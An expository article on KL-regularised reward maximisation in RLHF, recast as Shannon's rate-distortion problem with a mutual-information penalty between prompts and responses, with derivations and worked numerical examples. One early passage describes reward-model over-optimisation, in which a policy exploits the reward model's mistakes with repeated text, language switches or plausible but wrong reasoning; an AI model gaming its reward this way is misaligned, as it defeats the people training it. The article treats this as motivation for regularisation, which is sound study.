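# KL-regularised reward maximisation as a rate-distortion problem: penalising the mutual information between prompts and responses

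## The objective: policy, reward, KL penalty and mutual information

KL-regularised reward maximisation trains a system that responds to inputs, such as a language model that answers prompts, to maximise the average reward of its responses minus a penalty that grows as its behaviour moves away from a chosen starting point. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The method is best known for its use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that steers a language model towards answers people prefer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls a KL penalty the most popular way of restraining the optimisation and finds it in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

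Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. It studies how few bits a channel can carry while keeping the average error within a given limit. Under certain conditions, KL-regularised reward maximisation is the same problem, with the prompt as the message, the response as the channel's output, and lost reward as the error. The penalty that makes the match exact is the mutual information between prompt and response, which is roughly how much someone who sees only the response learns about the prompt. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys research that takes this view of decision-making and models behaviour as a channel with a limit on the bits it can send.

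### Prompts, policies and rewards

Let x be a prompt and y a response, and suppose for simplicity that there are finitely many of each. Prompts come from a fixed distribution p(x). The policy π(y|x) is the probability that the system gives response y to prompt x. It is stochastic, so the same prompt can produce different responses. In general reinforcement learning, x is a state and y is an action, but π is the same mathematical object.

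Information theorists call a policy a channel. *Information measures*, a set of 2016 lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, lists "channel" as one of several synonyms for a conditional probability distribution. The notes include examples of two extremes. In a deterministic system the input fixes the output, and in a decoupled system the output has the same distribution whatever the input. Most policies lie between these extremes.

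Averaging the policy over prompts gives the marginal response distribution,

m(y) = Σₓ p(x) π(y|x),

which is how often each response turns up overall.

The reward r(x,y) is a numerical score for response y to prompt x. In RLHF it usually comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human judgements. The policy's expected reward is Σₓ p(x) Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y).

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

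Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined it as minus the sum of each probability times its own logarithm. For responses that is

H(Y) = −Σ_y m(y) log m(y).

Entropy is zero when one response is certain, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all n possible responses are equally likely. The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, and the natural logarithm gives nats, which Shannon called "natural units". One nat is about 1.44 bits. Logarithms below are natural unless a figure is in bits. Shannon also defined the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which is the entropy of the response given each prompt, averaged over prompts. Knowing the prompt never raises the uncertainty on average, so H(Y|X) is at most H(Y).

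KL divergence compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)].

KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are equal (the MIT notes prove both facts with one application of Jensen's inequality). People often call it a distance, but as Lambert points out, it does not meet the formal requirements for one. One reason is that the order of P and Q matters. If P is a coin that always lands heads and Q is a fair coin, KL(P‖Q) is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, but KL(Q‖P) is infinite because the fair coin sometimes lands tails and the other never does. The policy comes first in the training objective's KL penalty, so the penalty is large when the policy often produces something that the comparison distribution makes very unlikely.

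Putting the policy first also makes the divergence an average over the policy's own responses, so a programmer can estimate it by sampling a response, computing its log-probability under each distribution and subtracting.

Mutual information is a particular KL divergence. It compares the actual joint distribution of prompts and responses with the one that would hold if the two were independent and each kept its own frequencies:

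I(X;Y) = Σₓ,_y p(x) π(y|x) log [ p(x) π(y|x) / (p(x) m(y)) ].

The factor p(x) cancels inside the logarithm. What remains is a second form of the same quantity:

I(X;Y) = Σₓ p(x) KL(π(·|x)‖m).

The dot stands for the whole distribution over responses. The second form is the KL divergence of each prompt's response distribution from the policy's overall response distribution, averaged over prompts. It is more useful for what follows because it already looks like a KL penalty. Expanding the logarithm gives a third expression, H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is the drop in uncertainty about the response from knowing the prompt. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the drop in uncertainty about the prompt from seeing the response.

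MIT OpenCourseWare gives two properties of mutual information that make simple cases easy to work out. It is zero exactly when prompt and response are independent. It is at most the smaller of H(X) and H(Y), with equality exactly when one variable determines the other.

### The penalised objective

Now take a prior q(y), a distribution over responses that does not depend on the prompt. The KL-regularised objective is

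J(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − (1/β) Σₓ p(x) KL(π(·|x)‖q).

The first term is expected reward. The second is the average KL divergence from the policy to the prior q(y), times 1/β. Here β is the inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Language-model training normally replaces q(y) with a reference policy conditioned on the prompt. This difference matters a good deal for the link to mutual information but does not affect the algebra in this section.

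The objective includes a penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and optimising hard against it leads the policy to exploit its mistakes. Lambert lists examples of this over-optimisation: nonsensical or repeated text, sudden switches of language, excessive special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches badly wrong answers. Responses like these are improbable under the starting model, so a policy that favours them incurs a large KL penalty.

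The second reason concerns forgetting. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL divergence between the starting and trained models predicted how much new training hurt performance on earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96. Their formula puts the starting model first, whereas the training penalty puts the trained model first. The result is therefore better evidence for staying close to the starting model in general than for this exact penalty.

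### The best policy for a fixed prior

With q fixed, the objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = q(y) exp(βr(x,y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y q(y) exp(βr(x,y)).

The derivation is short. Since q is fixed, no term in J ties one prompt to another, and it is enough to solve the problem for a single prompt x. For that prompt, put the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term. Reward minus penalty becomes

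−(1/β) Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / (q(y) exp(βr(x,y))) ].

This is almost a KL divergence. The one obstacle is that the denominator does not sum to one over responses. Its sum is Z(x), so divide by Z(x) and call the resulting distribution t(y|x), the "tilted" prior. The correction comes out of the sum as a separate term, and the expression equals

(1/β) log Z(x) − (1/β) KL(π(·|x)‖t(·|x)).

The policy appears only in the second term, which is never positive and is zero only when π equals t. So t is the unique optimal policy, and the best attainable value for the prompt is (1/β) log Z(x).

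*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains essentially this proof. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, stresses that the proof needs no calculus or convexity theory, only the fact that KL divergence is non-negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. He also notes that with infinitely many responses, Z(x) must be finite. A reward with an upper bound guarantees this.

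*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same answer by the more familiar method of Lagrange multipliers. It adds a multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one, sets the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, and solves for the logarithm of that probability. In both this paper and the *Power Distribution* paper, the base distribution may depend on the prompt, but this doesn't affect the argument because it treats one prompt at a time.

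Dymetman traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and then to Ziebart's maximum-entropy reinforcement learning in 2010. He says researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

Taking the ratio of two responses makes the solution easier to read, because Z(x) drops out:

log [π(y|x)/π(y′|x)] = log [q(y)/q(y′)] + β [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)].

The prior sets the starting odds, and each unit of extra reward adds β to the log-odds. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same constant to every response's reward for a given prompt leaves the policy unchanged.

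As β goes to zero, the penalty outweighs the reward and the policy becomes the prior q for every prompt. As β grows without limit, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response among those with nonzero probability under q, and splits ties in proportion to q. A response with zero probability under q keeps zero probability at every β, however high its reward. If q is uniform over k responses, the penalty for each prompt is log k minus the entropy of the policy's responses to it, so the objective amounts to reward plus an entropy bonus, which is the standard maximum-entropy objective in reinforcement learning.

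The meaning of β varies across this literature. Here 1/β multiplies the KL penalty, and the solution contains exp(βr). Lambert, Dymetman and both of the other 2026 papers multiply the KL term by β (or β with a subscript), so their solution contains exp(r/β) and a larger β means a stronger penalty. A β of 0.1 in their notation is therefore a β of 10 here. Dymetman also writes λ for 1/β, and his λ is the β of the formulas above.

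### A running example

In a constructed example, three equally likely prompts ask for the capitals of France, Japan and Kenya. There are four possible responses. Three are specific ("Paris", "Tokyo", "Nairobi") and one is generic ("You can find that in an atlas"). The reward is 1 for the correct specific answer, 0 for a wrong specific answer and 0.6 for the generic one, whatever the prompt.

A policy that always gives the generic answer has an expected reward of 0.6. Its response is the same for every prompt, so the mutual information between prompts and responses is 0.

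A policy that always gives the correct answer has an expected reward of 1. Each city turns up a third of the time, so m assigns each one probability 1/3, while π assigns the correct one probability 1. The KL divergence from π(·|x) to m is ln(1 ÷ 1/3) = ln 3 for every prompt, so the mutual information is also ln 3, about 1.10 nats or 1.58 bits. This equals the entropy of the prompt, because a response such as "Nairobi" identifies which question was asked.

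Responses can be varied and still have no mutual information with the prompt. A policy that names one of the three cities at random, whatever the question, has the same marginal distribution as the always-correct policy, and so the same response entropy, ln 3. But its mutual information is 0, because its responses don't depend on the prompt, and its expected reward is 1/3.

With a fixed prior that assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four responses, the exponential formula gives the same numbers for all three prompts, by symmetry.

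| β | Correct answer | Generic answer | Each wrong answer | Expected reward | KL to prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.006 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | below 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 1.38 |

As β rises, the generic answer first becomes more likely and then less likely. Differentiating the formula shows that a response gains probability while its reward is above the policy's current average. That average passes the generic answer's reward of 0.6 at a β of about 1.1, and after that the generic answer loses probability to the correct one.

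With this uniform prior, the always generic and always correct policies receive the same penalty. Each puts probability 1 on a response to which the prior gives 1/4, so each has a KL divergence of ln 4, about 1.39 nats, from the prior. But the mutual information is 0 for always generic and ln 3 for always correct. A KL penalty against an arbitrary fixed prior measures how far the policy is from that prior, and a policy can be far from it without using the prompt at all. The penalty equals the mutual information when the prior is the policy's own marginal response distribution, which is the optimal choice of prior.

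## Deriving the mutual-information penalty

To see why the marginal is the best prior, let the prior vary. Keep the rule that q(y) cannot depend on the prompt, and maximise the KL-regularised objective over the policy and the prior together:

max_π max_q { Σₓ p(x) Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − (1/β) Σₓ p(x) KL(π(·|x)‖q) }.

*Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx, 2019) poses the one-step problem this way, with states and actions in place of prompts and responses, then builds an algorithm for sequential tasks. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) gives the same derivation for a language model's prompts and responses.

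Expected reward does not contain q. For any given policy, then, the best prior is simply the one that makes the penalty smallest, and the problem becomes

max_π { Σₓ p(x) Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − (1/β) min_q Σₓ p(x) KL(π(·|x)‖q) }.

The inner problem is to find the single distribution over responses that is closest, on average over prompts, to the policy's response distribution.

### The identity and its proof

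For every policy π and every prompt-independent prior q,

Σₓ p(x) KL(π(·|x)‖q) = I(X;Y) + KL(m‖q).

To prove it, multiply and divide by m(y) inside the logarithm of the KL term:

log [π(y|x)/q(y)] = log [π(y|x)/m(y)] + log [m(y)/q(y)].

We average each term over prompts and responses, with weights p(x)π(y|x). The left side becomes the average KL divergence to the prior. The first term on the right becomes Σₓ p(x) KL(π(·|x)‖m), which is the mutual information in its second form. The last term doesn't contain x, so we can sum its weights over prompts, which gives m(y) by definition. The term becomes Σ_y m(y) log [m(y)/q(y)], which is KL(m‖q).

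The equation still holds when some probabilities are zero. A response with m(y) = 0 never occurs, so it adds nothing to either side. If q(y) = 0 for a response that the policy produces, both sides are infinite.

The prior now appears only in KL(m‖q), which is never negative and is zero only when q equals m. So the marginal is the unique best prior, and the average KL that remains is the mutual information. Substituting this into the objective gives

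max_π { Σₓ p(x) Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − (1/β) I(X;Y) }.

The identity is analogous to a decomposition in statistics. The average squared distance from a set of points to any location equals the variance of the points plus the squared distance from their mean to that location, so the mean is the location that minimises this average. In the identity, m corresponds to the mean and the mutual information to the variance. The result depends on the policy coming first in the KL divergence. With the order reversed, the best prior would be a normalised geometric mean of the response distributions, and the remaining penalty would not be the mutual information.

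The standard reference for this step is Lemma 10.8.1 in Cover and Thomas (2006), *Elements of Information Theory*, and Grau-Moya and colleagues cite that lemma. Cover and Thomas show that the closest distribution to p(x)p(y|x) in KL divergence, among those of the form p(x)r(y) with r independent of x, is the one in which r is the marginal m. Their proof subtracts the divergence at m from the divergence at an arbitrary r and obtains KL(m‖r), which is a rearrangement of the identity above.

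Tutunov and colleagues state the lemma correctly, but their explanation of it is misleading. They write that the closer the prior is to the policy, the better it captures the dependence between prompt and response. A prior that does not depend on the prompt captures none of that dependence. Mutual information is the KL divergence from the policy to the best such prior, averaged over prompts. They also misplace β in the solution for a fixed reference policy, where they multiply the penalty by 1/β but write exp(r/β). The correct factor is exp(βr), as in their later formula for a general prior.

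The exponential solution for a fixed prior carries over to the joint problem with m in place of q:

π(y|x) = m(y) exp(βr(x,y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y m(y) exp(βr(x,y)).

But m depends on the policy, so this equation is a condition the optimal policy must satisfy, and solving it usually takes an iterative method. Cover and Thomas reach the same form by differentiating the mutual information directly. Changing the policy also changes the marginal, which adds a term to the derivative, but that term cancels another that comes from differentiating π(y|x) log π(y|x).

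### What a fixed prior penalises

For any fixed prior q that does not depend on the prompt, the KL penalty is an upper bound on the information penalty. Before the factor 1/β, the gap is KL(m‖q), where m is the overall distribution of responses. The KL penalty therefore penalises both how much the responses depend on the prompt and how far m is from q.

The capitals example shows how different the two parts can be. The prior is again uniform over the four possible answers, and all figures are in nats.

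| Policy | Average KL to prior | I(X;Y) | KL(m‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always generic | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Always correct | 1.39 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Random city | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Optimal for this prior at β = 5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

In each row the last two columns add up to the first. For the always-correct policy, m puts probability 1/3 on each city and 0 on the generic answer, so KL(m‖q) is ln(4/3), or 0.29. Adding the mutual information, ln 3, gives ln 4. For the policy in the last row, m puts about 0.29 on each city and 0.12 on the generic answer. This is close to uniform, so KL(m‖q) is small and nearly all of the penalty comes from the mutual information.

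The choice of penalty can change which policy scores higher. Under the uniform prior, the always-generic and always-correct policies have the same penalty, so the always-correct policy scores higher at every β by 0.4, the difference in their rewards. Under the information penalty, the always-generic policy scores 0.6 at every β because giving every prompt the same answer incurs no penalty, while the always-correct policy scores 1 − 1.10/β. The generic policy therefore scores higher whenever β is below about 2.75, though neither policy need be the best available.

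The bound also lets us use the average KL to a prompt-independent prior as an upper limit on the mutual information, but not as an estimate of it. If the average KL is 0.1 nats, the responses carry at most 0.1 nats of information about the prompt. An average KL of 5 nats shows only that the mutual information is between 0 and 5 nats.

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, use the bound to interpret a learned prior. Alongside the main policy, they train a "default policy" and hide some or all of the input from it. When the default policy sees none of the input, the KL penalty bounds the mutual information between input and action. When it sees part of the input, the penalty bounds the conditional mutual information, which is how much the action reveals about the hidden part once the visible part is known. They point out that optimising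 the default policy amounts to supervised learning on the main policy's behaviour, which in the simple prompt-response case means fitting q to sampled responses by maximum likelihood. Any error in the fit remains in the penalty as KL(m‖q).

### Entropy regularisation as the uniform-prior case

A uniform prior turns the penalised objective into reward plus an entropy bonus, apart from a constant:

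expected reward + (1/β) H(Y|X).

This is called entropy regularisation. Writing the mutual information as H(Y) − H(Y|X) puts the information-penalised objective in a similar form:

expected reward + (1/β) [H(Y|X) − H(Y)].

Both objectives favour randomness in the response to a given prompt. The second also subtracts the entropy of the overall distribution of responses, so it favours policies that use the same few responses for many prompts.

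Grau-Moya and colleagues object to the uniform prior because it spreads probability over actions that are rarely useful. Galashov and colleagues find the case for it less obvious when the action space is large or high-dimensional. Language is an extreme example, since nearly all strings of words are nonsense.

Adding 1,000 nonsense responses, each with reward 0, to the capitals example shows the problem. At β = 5, the optimal policy for a uniform prior over all 1,004 responses gives the correct answer about 13% of the time, down from 87% before the addition. It gives nonsense about 85% of the time because the nonsense responses, though individually unlikely, are so numerous.

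Under the information penalty, the optimal policy never produces nonsense, whatever the value of β. If a policy sometimes produces nonsense, replacing each nonsense response with the generic answer raises expected reward, because the generic answer has a reward of 0.6. The replacement cannot increase the mutual information, because merging responses cannot make the output more informative about the prompt. The new policy is therefore better. No one has to specify in advance which responses are useless, because the optimal prior gives them zero probability.

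### Why every local optimum is global

For a fixed prompt distribution, mutual information is a convex function of the policy. If a coin toss, independent of the prompt, decides which of two policies answers, someone who sees both the coin and the response learns, on average, the weighted average of the two policies' mutual informations about the prompt, and someone who sees only the response cannot learn more. The mutual information of the mixed policy is therefore at most that weighted average, which is the definition of convexity.

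Expected reward is linear in the policy, and I(X;Y) is convex in the policy when the prompt distribution is fixed. Expected reward minus (1/β)I(X;Y) is therefore concave, so any local maximum is global. Cover and Thomas describe the closely related problem of minimising mutual information under a limit on average distortion as a standard convex minimisation.

There can still be more than one optimal policy. With a fixed prior the optimum is unique because the objective is strictly concave, as *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models as they generate text, shows. The information-penalised objective is concave but not always strictly so. Suppose the capitals example had two wordings of the generic answer with the same reward. A policy could split its generic answers between them in any proportion without changing its reward or mutual information, as long as the proportion was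 the same for every prompt. A fixed prior would determine the proportion, but an optimised prior adjusts to whichever one the policy uses.

The objective is concave in the table of probabilities π(y|x). A neural network computes these probabilities as a nonlinear function of its weights, so the objective is generally not concave in the weights, and gradient training may still end at a poor solution.

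### Conditions to check

Anyone who wants to call a KL penalty a mutual-information penalty needs to check three things.

1. The prior does not see the prompt. If it did, and training were free to optimise it, the best prior would copy the policy for every prompt and the penalty would fall to zero. Galashov and colleagues hide information from their default policy for exactly this reason. Freezing a prompt-dependent prior avoids the collapse, but the resulting penalty is still not the mutual information between prompt and response.

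2. The prior is optimised, or equals the marginal for some other reason. The marginal changes as the policy trains, so a prior that matched it at the start may not match it later. Tutunov and colleagues first derive the information penalty with an optimised prior and then let users specify the prior by hand in their training method, MI-DPO. The identity does not make the penalty equal to mutual information for an arbitrary choice of that kind.

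3. The prompt distribution p(x) does not depend on the policy. This holds when prompts come from a fixed dataset and the system answers each one once. It fails in a conversation, where a response affects what the user writes next, and in most reinforcement learning, where actions affect which states come up.

If the last condition fails, the identity still holds for any policy paired with the prompt distribution that policy brings about. The argument for concavity fails, however, because changing the policy now also changes the weights p(x), and expected reward need not be linear in the policy. Researchers still use the penalty in such settings. In their sequential version, Grau-Moya and colleagues average over the states that the policy visits, giving later states less weight. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also penalises the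 mutual information between states and actions in a sequential task, with a marginal action prior that adapts during learning. In that paper, a larger β means a stronger penalty, the reverse of the convention here.

The size of the penalty depends on which prompt distribution p(x) is fixed. The always-correct policy in the capitals example has a mutual information of 1.10 nats when the three countries are equally likely. If half the prompts ask about Kenya and a quarter about each of the others, the mutual information falls to 1.04 nats. If every prompt asks about Kenya, it is zero, because the response is always "Nairobi" and gives no information about the prompt.

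## Reading the problem as rate-distortion

Once the prior is optimal, the problem is to maximise expected reward minus (1/β) I(X;Y). Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, studied the same trade-off for communication. A source emits letters x at random with known probabilities p(x). A receiver has to end up with a reproduction y of each letter, which need not be exact. A table of non-negative numbers d(x,y), the distortion measure, gives the cost of ending up with y when the source letter was x. Shannon asked how much information about the letters has to get through if the average cost may not exceed D. The answer is the rate-distortion function:

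R(D) = min I(X;Y) over all channels π(y|x) with Σₓ p(x) Σ_y π(y|x) d(x,y) ≤ D.

The source distribution stays fixed while the channel varies. Shannon described R(D) as the source's "equivalent rate", meaning that anyone who can tolerate distortion D may treat the source as producing only R(D) of information per letter.

Cover and Thomas work out the simplest case in *Elements of Information Theory*. The source is a coin, and distortion is 1 for a wrong reproduction and 0 for a right one. For a fair coin, R(D) is one bit minus the entropy of an event with probability D, for D up to one half. Reporting every toss correctly takes 1 bit per toss, and allowing one error in ten reduces this to 0.53 bits.

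### The correspondence

| Rate-distortion theory | Reward maximisation |
|---|---|
| Source letter x, with probability p(x) | Prompt |
| Channel π(y\|x) | Policy |
| Reproduction y | Response |
| Distortion d(x,y) | Negative reward, −r(x,y) |
| Transmission rate I(X;Y) | Mutual information between prompt and response |
| Multiplier on the distortion | Inverse temperature β |

The word "reproduction" is awkward for language models, since an answer like "Nairobi" does not resemble a question about Kenya. Most textbook examples draw the reproductions from the same alphabet as the source letters, but neither the definition nor Shannon's theorem requires this. The distortion measure can be any table of penalties, including one that scores answers to questions.

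Distortions can't be negative, but −r(x,y) is negative whenever the reward is positive. We therefore define d(x,y) as the best reward available for prompt x minus r(x,y). This adds the same amount to −r(x,y) for every response to a given prompt, so the optimal policies don't change. In the capitals example, the distortion is 0 for the correct city, 0.4 for the generic answer and 1 for a wrong city. The usual proof of the theorem also assumes that the distortion is bounded, which rules out rewards that fall without limit.

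The last row of the table comes from the penalised version of Shannon's problem, which is to minimise I(X;Y) plus β times the expected distortion. Dividing by β and changing the sign gives expected reward minus (1/β) I(X;Y), up to a constant.

### From a limit to a penalty

An engineer working with a link of limited capacity would start with a limit on the mutual information rather than a penalty on it. The reward-rate function V(C) is the highest expected reward of any policy with I(X;Y) at most C. It equals the distortion-rate function (the inverse of R(D)) with its sign changed.

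At C = 0 the response cannot depend on the prompt, so V(0) is the average reward of the best single response, which is 0.6 in the capitals example. V never falls as C rises, because a looser limit permits more policies. V stops rising once C reaches the lowest rate that allows the maximum reward, which is ln 3 in the capitals example.

V is also concave because expected reward is linear in the policy and mutual information is convex in it. If we average the best policies for two rate limits, the resulting policy has the average of their expected rewards, and its rate is at most the average of the two limits. The best policy for that average limit therefore has at least as high an expected reward.

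Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, present the constrained and penalised problems as equivalent. For one direction of the equivalence, suppose a policy maximises the penalised objective for some β, and let C be its rate. No policy with a rate of C or less can have a higher reward, since it would then have a higher penalised score. The policy is therefore also optimal under the limit C.

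For the other direction, choose a limit C between zero and the point where V levels off. Because V is concave, some straight line touches its graph at C and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let 1/β be the slope of that line. Then V(C′) − C′/β is largest at C′ = C, so a policy that is optimal for the limit C also maximises the penalised objective with that β. Where V is smooth, its slope is

dV/dC = 1/β.

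So 1/β is the rate at which the attainable reward rises as the limit on information is raised. At β = 5, raising the limit by 0.01 nats raises the attainable reward by about 0.002.

Several rates can share the same β. This happens when the rate-distortion curve has a straight segment, where the slope is constant and one β fits a whole range of optimal policies. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026), a tutorial on coin-like sources, gives the usual recipe for tracing the whole curve, which is to sweep the multiplier over all positive values. This works for the tutorial's own source because its curve has no straight segments.

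*A Communication Optimal Transport Approach to the Computation of Rate Distortion Functions* (2022) contains a small example with two source letters, which have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and three outputs. Two of the outputs are specific, each with distortion 0 for one letter and 1 for the other. The third has distortion 0.3 for either letter, much like the generic answer about the atlas. The rate-distortion curve is straight between distortions of about 0.14 and 0.25. At the low-distortion end, the optimal channel uses only the two specific outputs. At the high-distortion end, it uses the third output and the specific output for the more common letter. Solving the example gives a β of about 1.8 along the whole segment, while the rate falls from about 0.26 to 0.06 nats as distortion increases.

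The segment appears because the best set of outputs changes. A channel restricted to fewer outputs has its own rate-distortion curve, which may be optimal for only some distortions. *Root Tracking for Rate-Distortion* (2022) studies these restricted curves. Between the point where one set of outputs stops being best and the point where another starts, a mixture of the two channels does better than either set alone, and varying the weights of the mixture traces a straight line.

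The capitals example also has a segment, which runs from a rate of 0 to about 0.53 nats at a β of about 2.28. For a slightly smaller β the optimal policy always gives the generic answer, and for a slightly larger β it never does. Tuning β cannot select a rate of 0.3 nats, because at the critical β every rate on the segment has the same penalised score.

The simplest remedy is to take the policies at the two ends of the segment and choose between them with a biased coin for each prompt. The mixture's rate then equals the weighted average of the two rates, because a lower rate would put the mixture above V. Another remedy is to hold the constraint fixed and adjust the multiplier during the optimisation. The optimal transport paper does this to get accurate points along its segment.

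### What the policy discards

Leibfried and Grau-Moya interpret the agent as a channel that has to drop the information in its input that has little effect on reward. The exponential solution makes this precise. For two prompts x and x′ and two responses y and y′ that the policy uses, the marginal cancels and

log [π(y|x)/π(y′|x)] − log [π(y|x′)/π(y′|x′)] = β {[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] − [r(x′,y) − r(x′,y′)]}.

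A difference between two prompts affects the policy's odds only if it changes how the responses compare in reward. "What is the capital of Kenya?" and "Name Kenya's capital" have the same rewards for every response, so the optimal policy responds to them with the same probabilities at every β. (Any fixed prior that does not see the prompt would cancel in the same way.)

The optimal policy partly preserves distinctions that have a small effect on reward. Suppose each prompt asks for one of two cities and one of two tones, with all four combinations equally likely. The right city adds 1 to the reward and the right tone adds 0.2. At β = 5, the optimal policy gets the city right about 99% of the time and the tone right about 73% of the time. Its responses carry 0.65 nats of information about the requested city and 0.11 nats about the requested tone.

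With continuous variables, a distinction can disappear altogether. *Elements of Information Theory* treats a source that emits several independent Gaussian variables, with squared error as the distortion. The optimal code leaves the same average error in every variable it describes, and it doesn't describe variables whose variance is below a threshold. In the penalised form, the threshold is 1/(2β). With variances of 4 and 0.5 and a β of 0.5, the threshold is 1, so the code uses 0.69 nats on the first variable and none on the second, which the receiver estimates by its mean.

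### Rate is not capacity

Leibfried and Grau-Moya call the I(S,A) that they bound a "channel capacity". In information theory, a channel's capacity is the largest mutual information between its input and output over all input distributions p(x), with the channel held fixed. To find R(D), we instead hold p(x) fixed and minimise the mutual information over channels.

A policy's rate can be far below its capacity. The policy that always names the correct capital has a capacity of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, whichever prompts it receives. If 99% of prompts ask about Kenya and the rest are split evenly between France and Japan, its rate is only 0.06 nats, so a limit of 0.1 nats on the rate would allow it. If users later asked about the three countries equally often, its rate would rise to 1.10 nats. A penalty on the rate therefore restrains behaviour on the prompts used in training but gives no guarantee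 for a different mix, whereas a limit on capacity would hold for every mix.

"Capacity" is an apt name for the limit C if a physical link connects whoever sees the prompt to whoever produces the response. A link that can carry at most C nats per prompt keeps I(X;Y) at or below C for every policy. The survey by Arumugam and colleagues uses "capacity-limited" in this sense.

### What the bits mean

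Shannon's theorem gives R(D) its practical meaning in terms of codes for long blocks. An encoder maps a block of n source letters to one of 2^(nR) messages, where R is in bits per letter, and a decoder maps the message to n reproductions. The distortion of the block is the average distortion of its letters. For independent letters from the same distribution, *Elements of Information Theory* proves that R(D) is the lowest rate at which such codes can reach distortion D as n grows without limit.

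Encoding letters in blocks helps even when the letters are unrelated. A fixed-length label for one of three capitals takes 2 bits. Five capitals in a row have 243 possible combinations, which fit into 8 bits, or 1.6 bits each, and longer blocks approach the limit of 1.58. The gain can be larger when errors are allowed. For a Gaussian variable, the best one-bit description of a single sample leaves a squared error of about 36% of the variance, while long blocks at one bit per sample can bring it down to 25%.

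Codes may approach the rate-distortion limit slowly as the block length grows. *Critical Behavior in Lossy Source Coding* (Dembo and Kontoyiannis, 2000) shows that when codes hold the distortion fixed and let the length vary, the number of bits for a block of n letters generally differs from nR(D) by an amount of order √n. The exception is a discrete source whose letters are all equally likely.

A deployed language model, by contrast, receives the whole prompt and answers prompts one at a time, with no encoder collecting them into blocks. I(X;Y) is still well defined, but here it measures how strongly the distribution of responses varies with the prompt, and no hardware limits it. It also doesn't measure computation. Deciding whether a thousand-digit number is prime takes a lot of computation, yet a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit about the number.

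### Sending actions to remote agents

In some systems the link is real. In *Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits*, Pase, Gündüz and Zorzi (2022) consider a contextual bandit, in which a learner repeatedly sees a context, picks one of K options ("arms") and receives a random reward. N agents face the same problem, each with its own context. A remote decision-maker sees the contexts and sends one message per round to a controller, which passes an arm to each agent. In their advertising example, the content owner knows who is visiting a website and another party places the adverts. With B possible messages, the rate is (log₂ B)/N bits per agent.

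In the limit of large N, the lowest rate that conveys a policy perfectly is I(S;A), the mutual information between contexts and arms. A policy is conveyed perfectly if contexts and arms occur together with the frequencies the policy would produce, even if the agents don't pull the particular arms that the decision-maker would have sampled.

Pase and colleagues then ask what rate lets the system learn. When each context has one best arm, the optimal policy is deterministic, so its mutual information equals H(A*), the entropy of the best arm. Above that rate, with enough agents, the average loss per round can shrink to zero. Below it, the agents keep losing some reward in every round, so a penalty that holds the rate below H(A*) causes a loss that further training cannot remove. Pase and colleagues warn that the penalty's weight needs careful tuning. In their own scheme, the rate limit determines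 the weight in each round.

When the limit is too tight for the intended policy π, the decision-maker has to substitute a compressed policy Q. If the distortion is the average of KL(Q‖π), the best Q is proportional to

Q̃(a)^λ π(a|s)^(1−λ),

where Q̃ is the marginal distribution of arms under Q. At λ = 0 this is the intended policy. At λ = 1 the arms no longer depend on the context, and the rate is zero.

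Their simulations had 16 contexts, 16 arms and 50 agents. In the first, the contexts shared two best arms, so H(A*) was 1 bit, and the limit was also 1 bit. Agents using the optimal compressed policies did about as well as agents with no limit. But the compressed-policy agents sampled from the theoretical optimum, which an actual code reaches only as the number of agents grows. The better practical evidence comes from a scheme that sorts contexts into clusters, sends each agent's cluster label and uses one policy per cluster. One version outperformed the agents with no limit. Pase and colleagues think this is because two policies are enough for this problem and learning sixteen is wasteful. Another version, which reversed the arguments of the KL divergence when forming the clusters, failed to converge.

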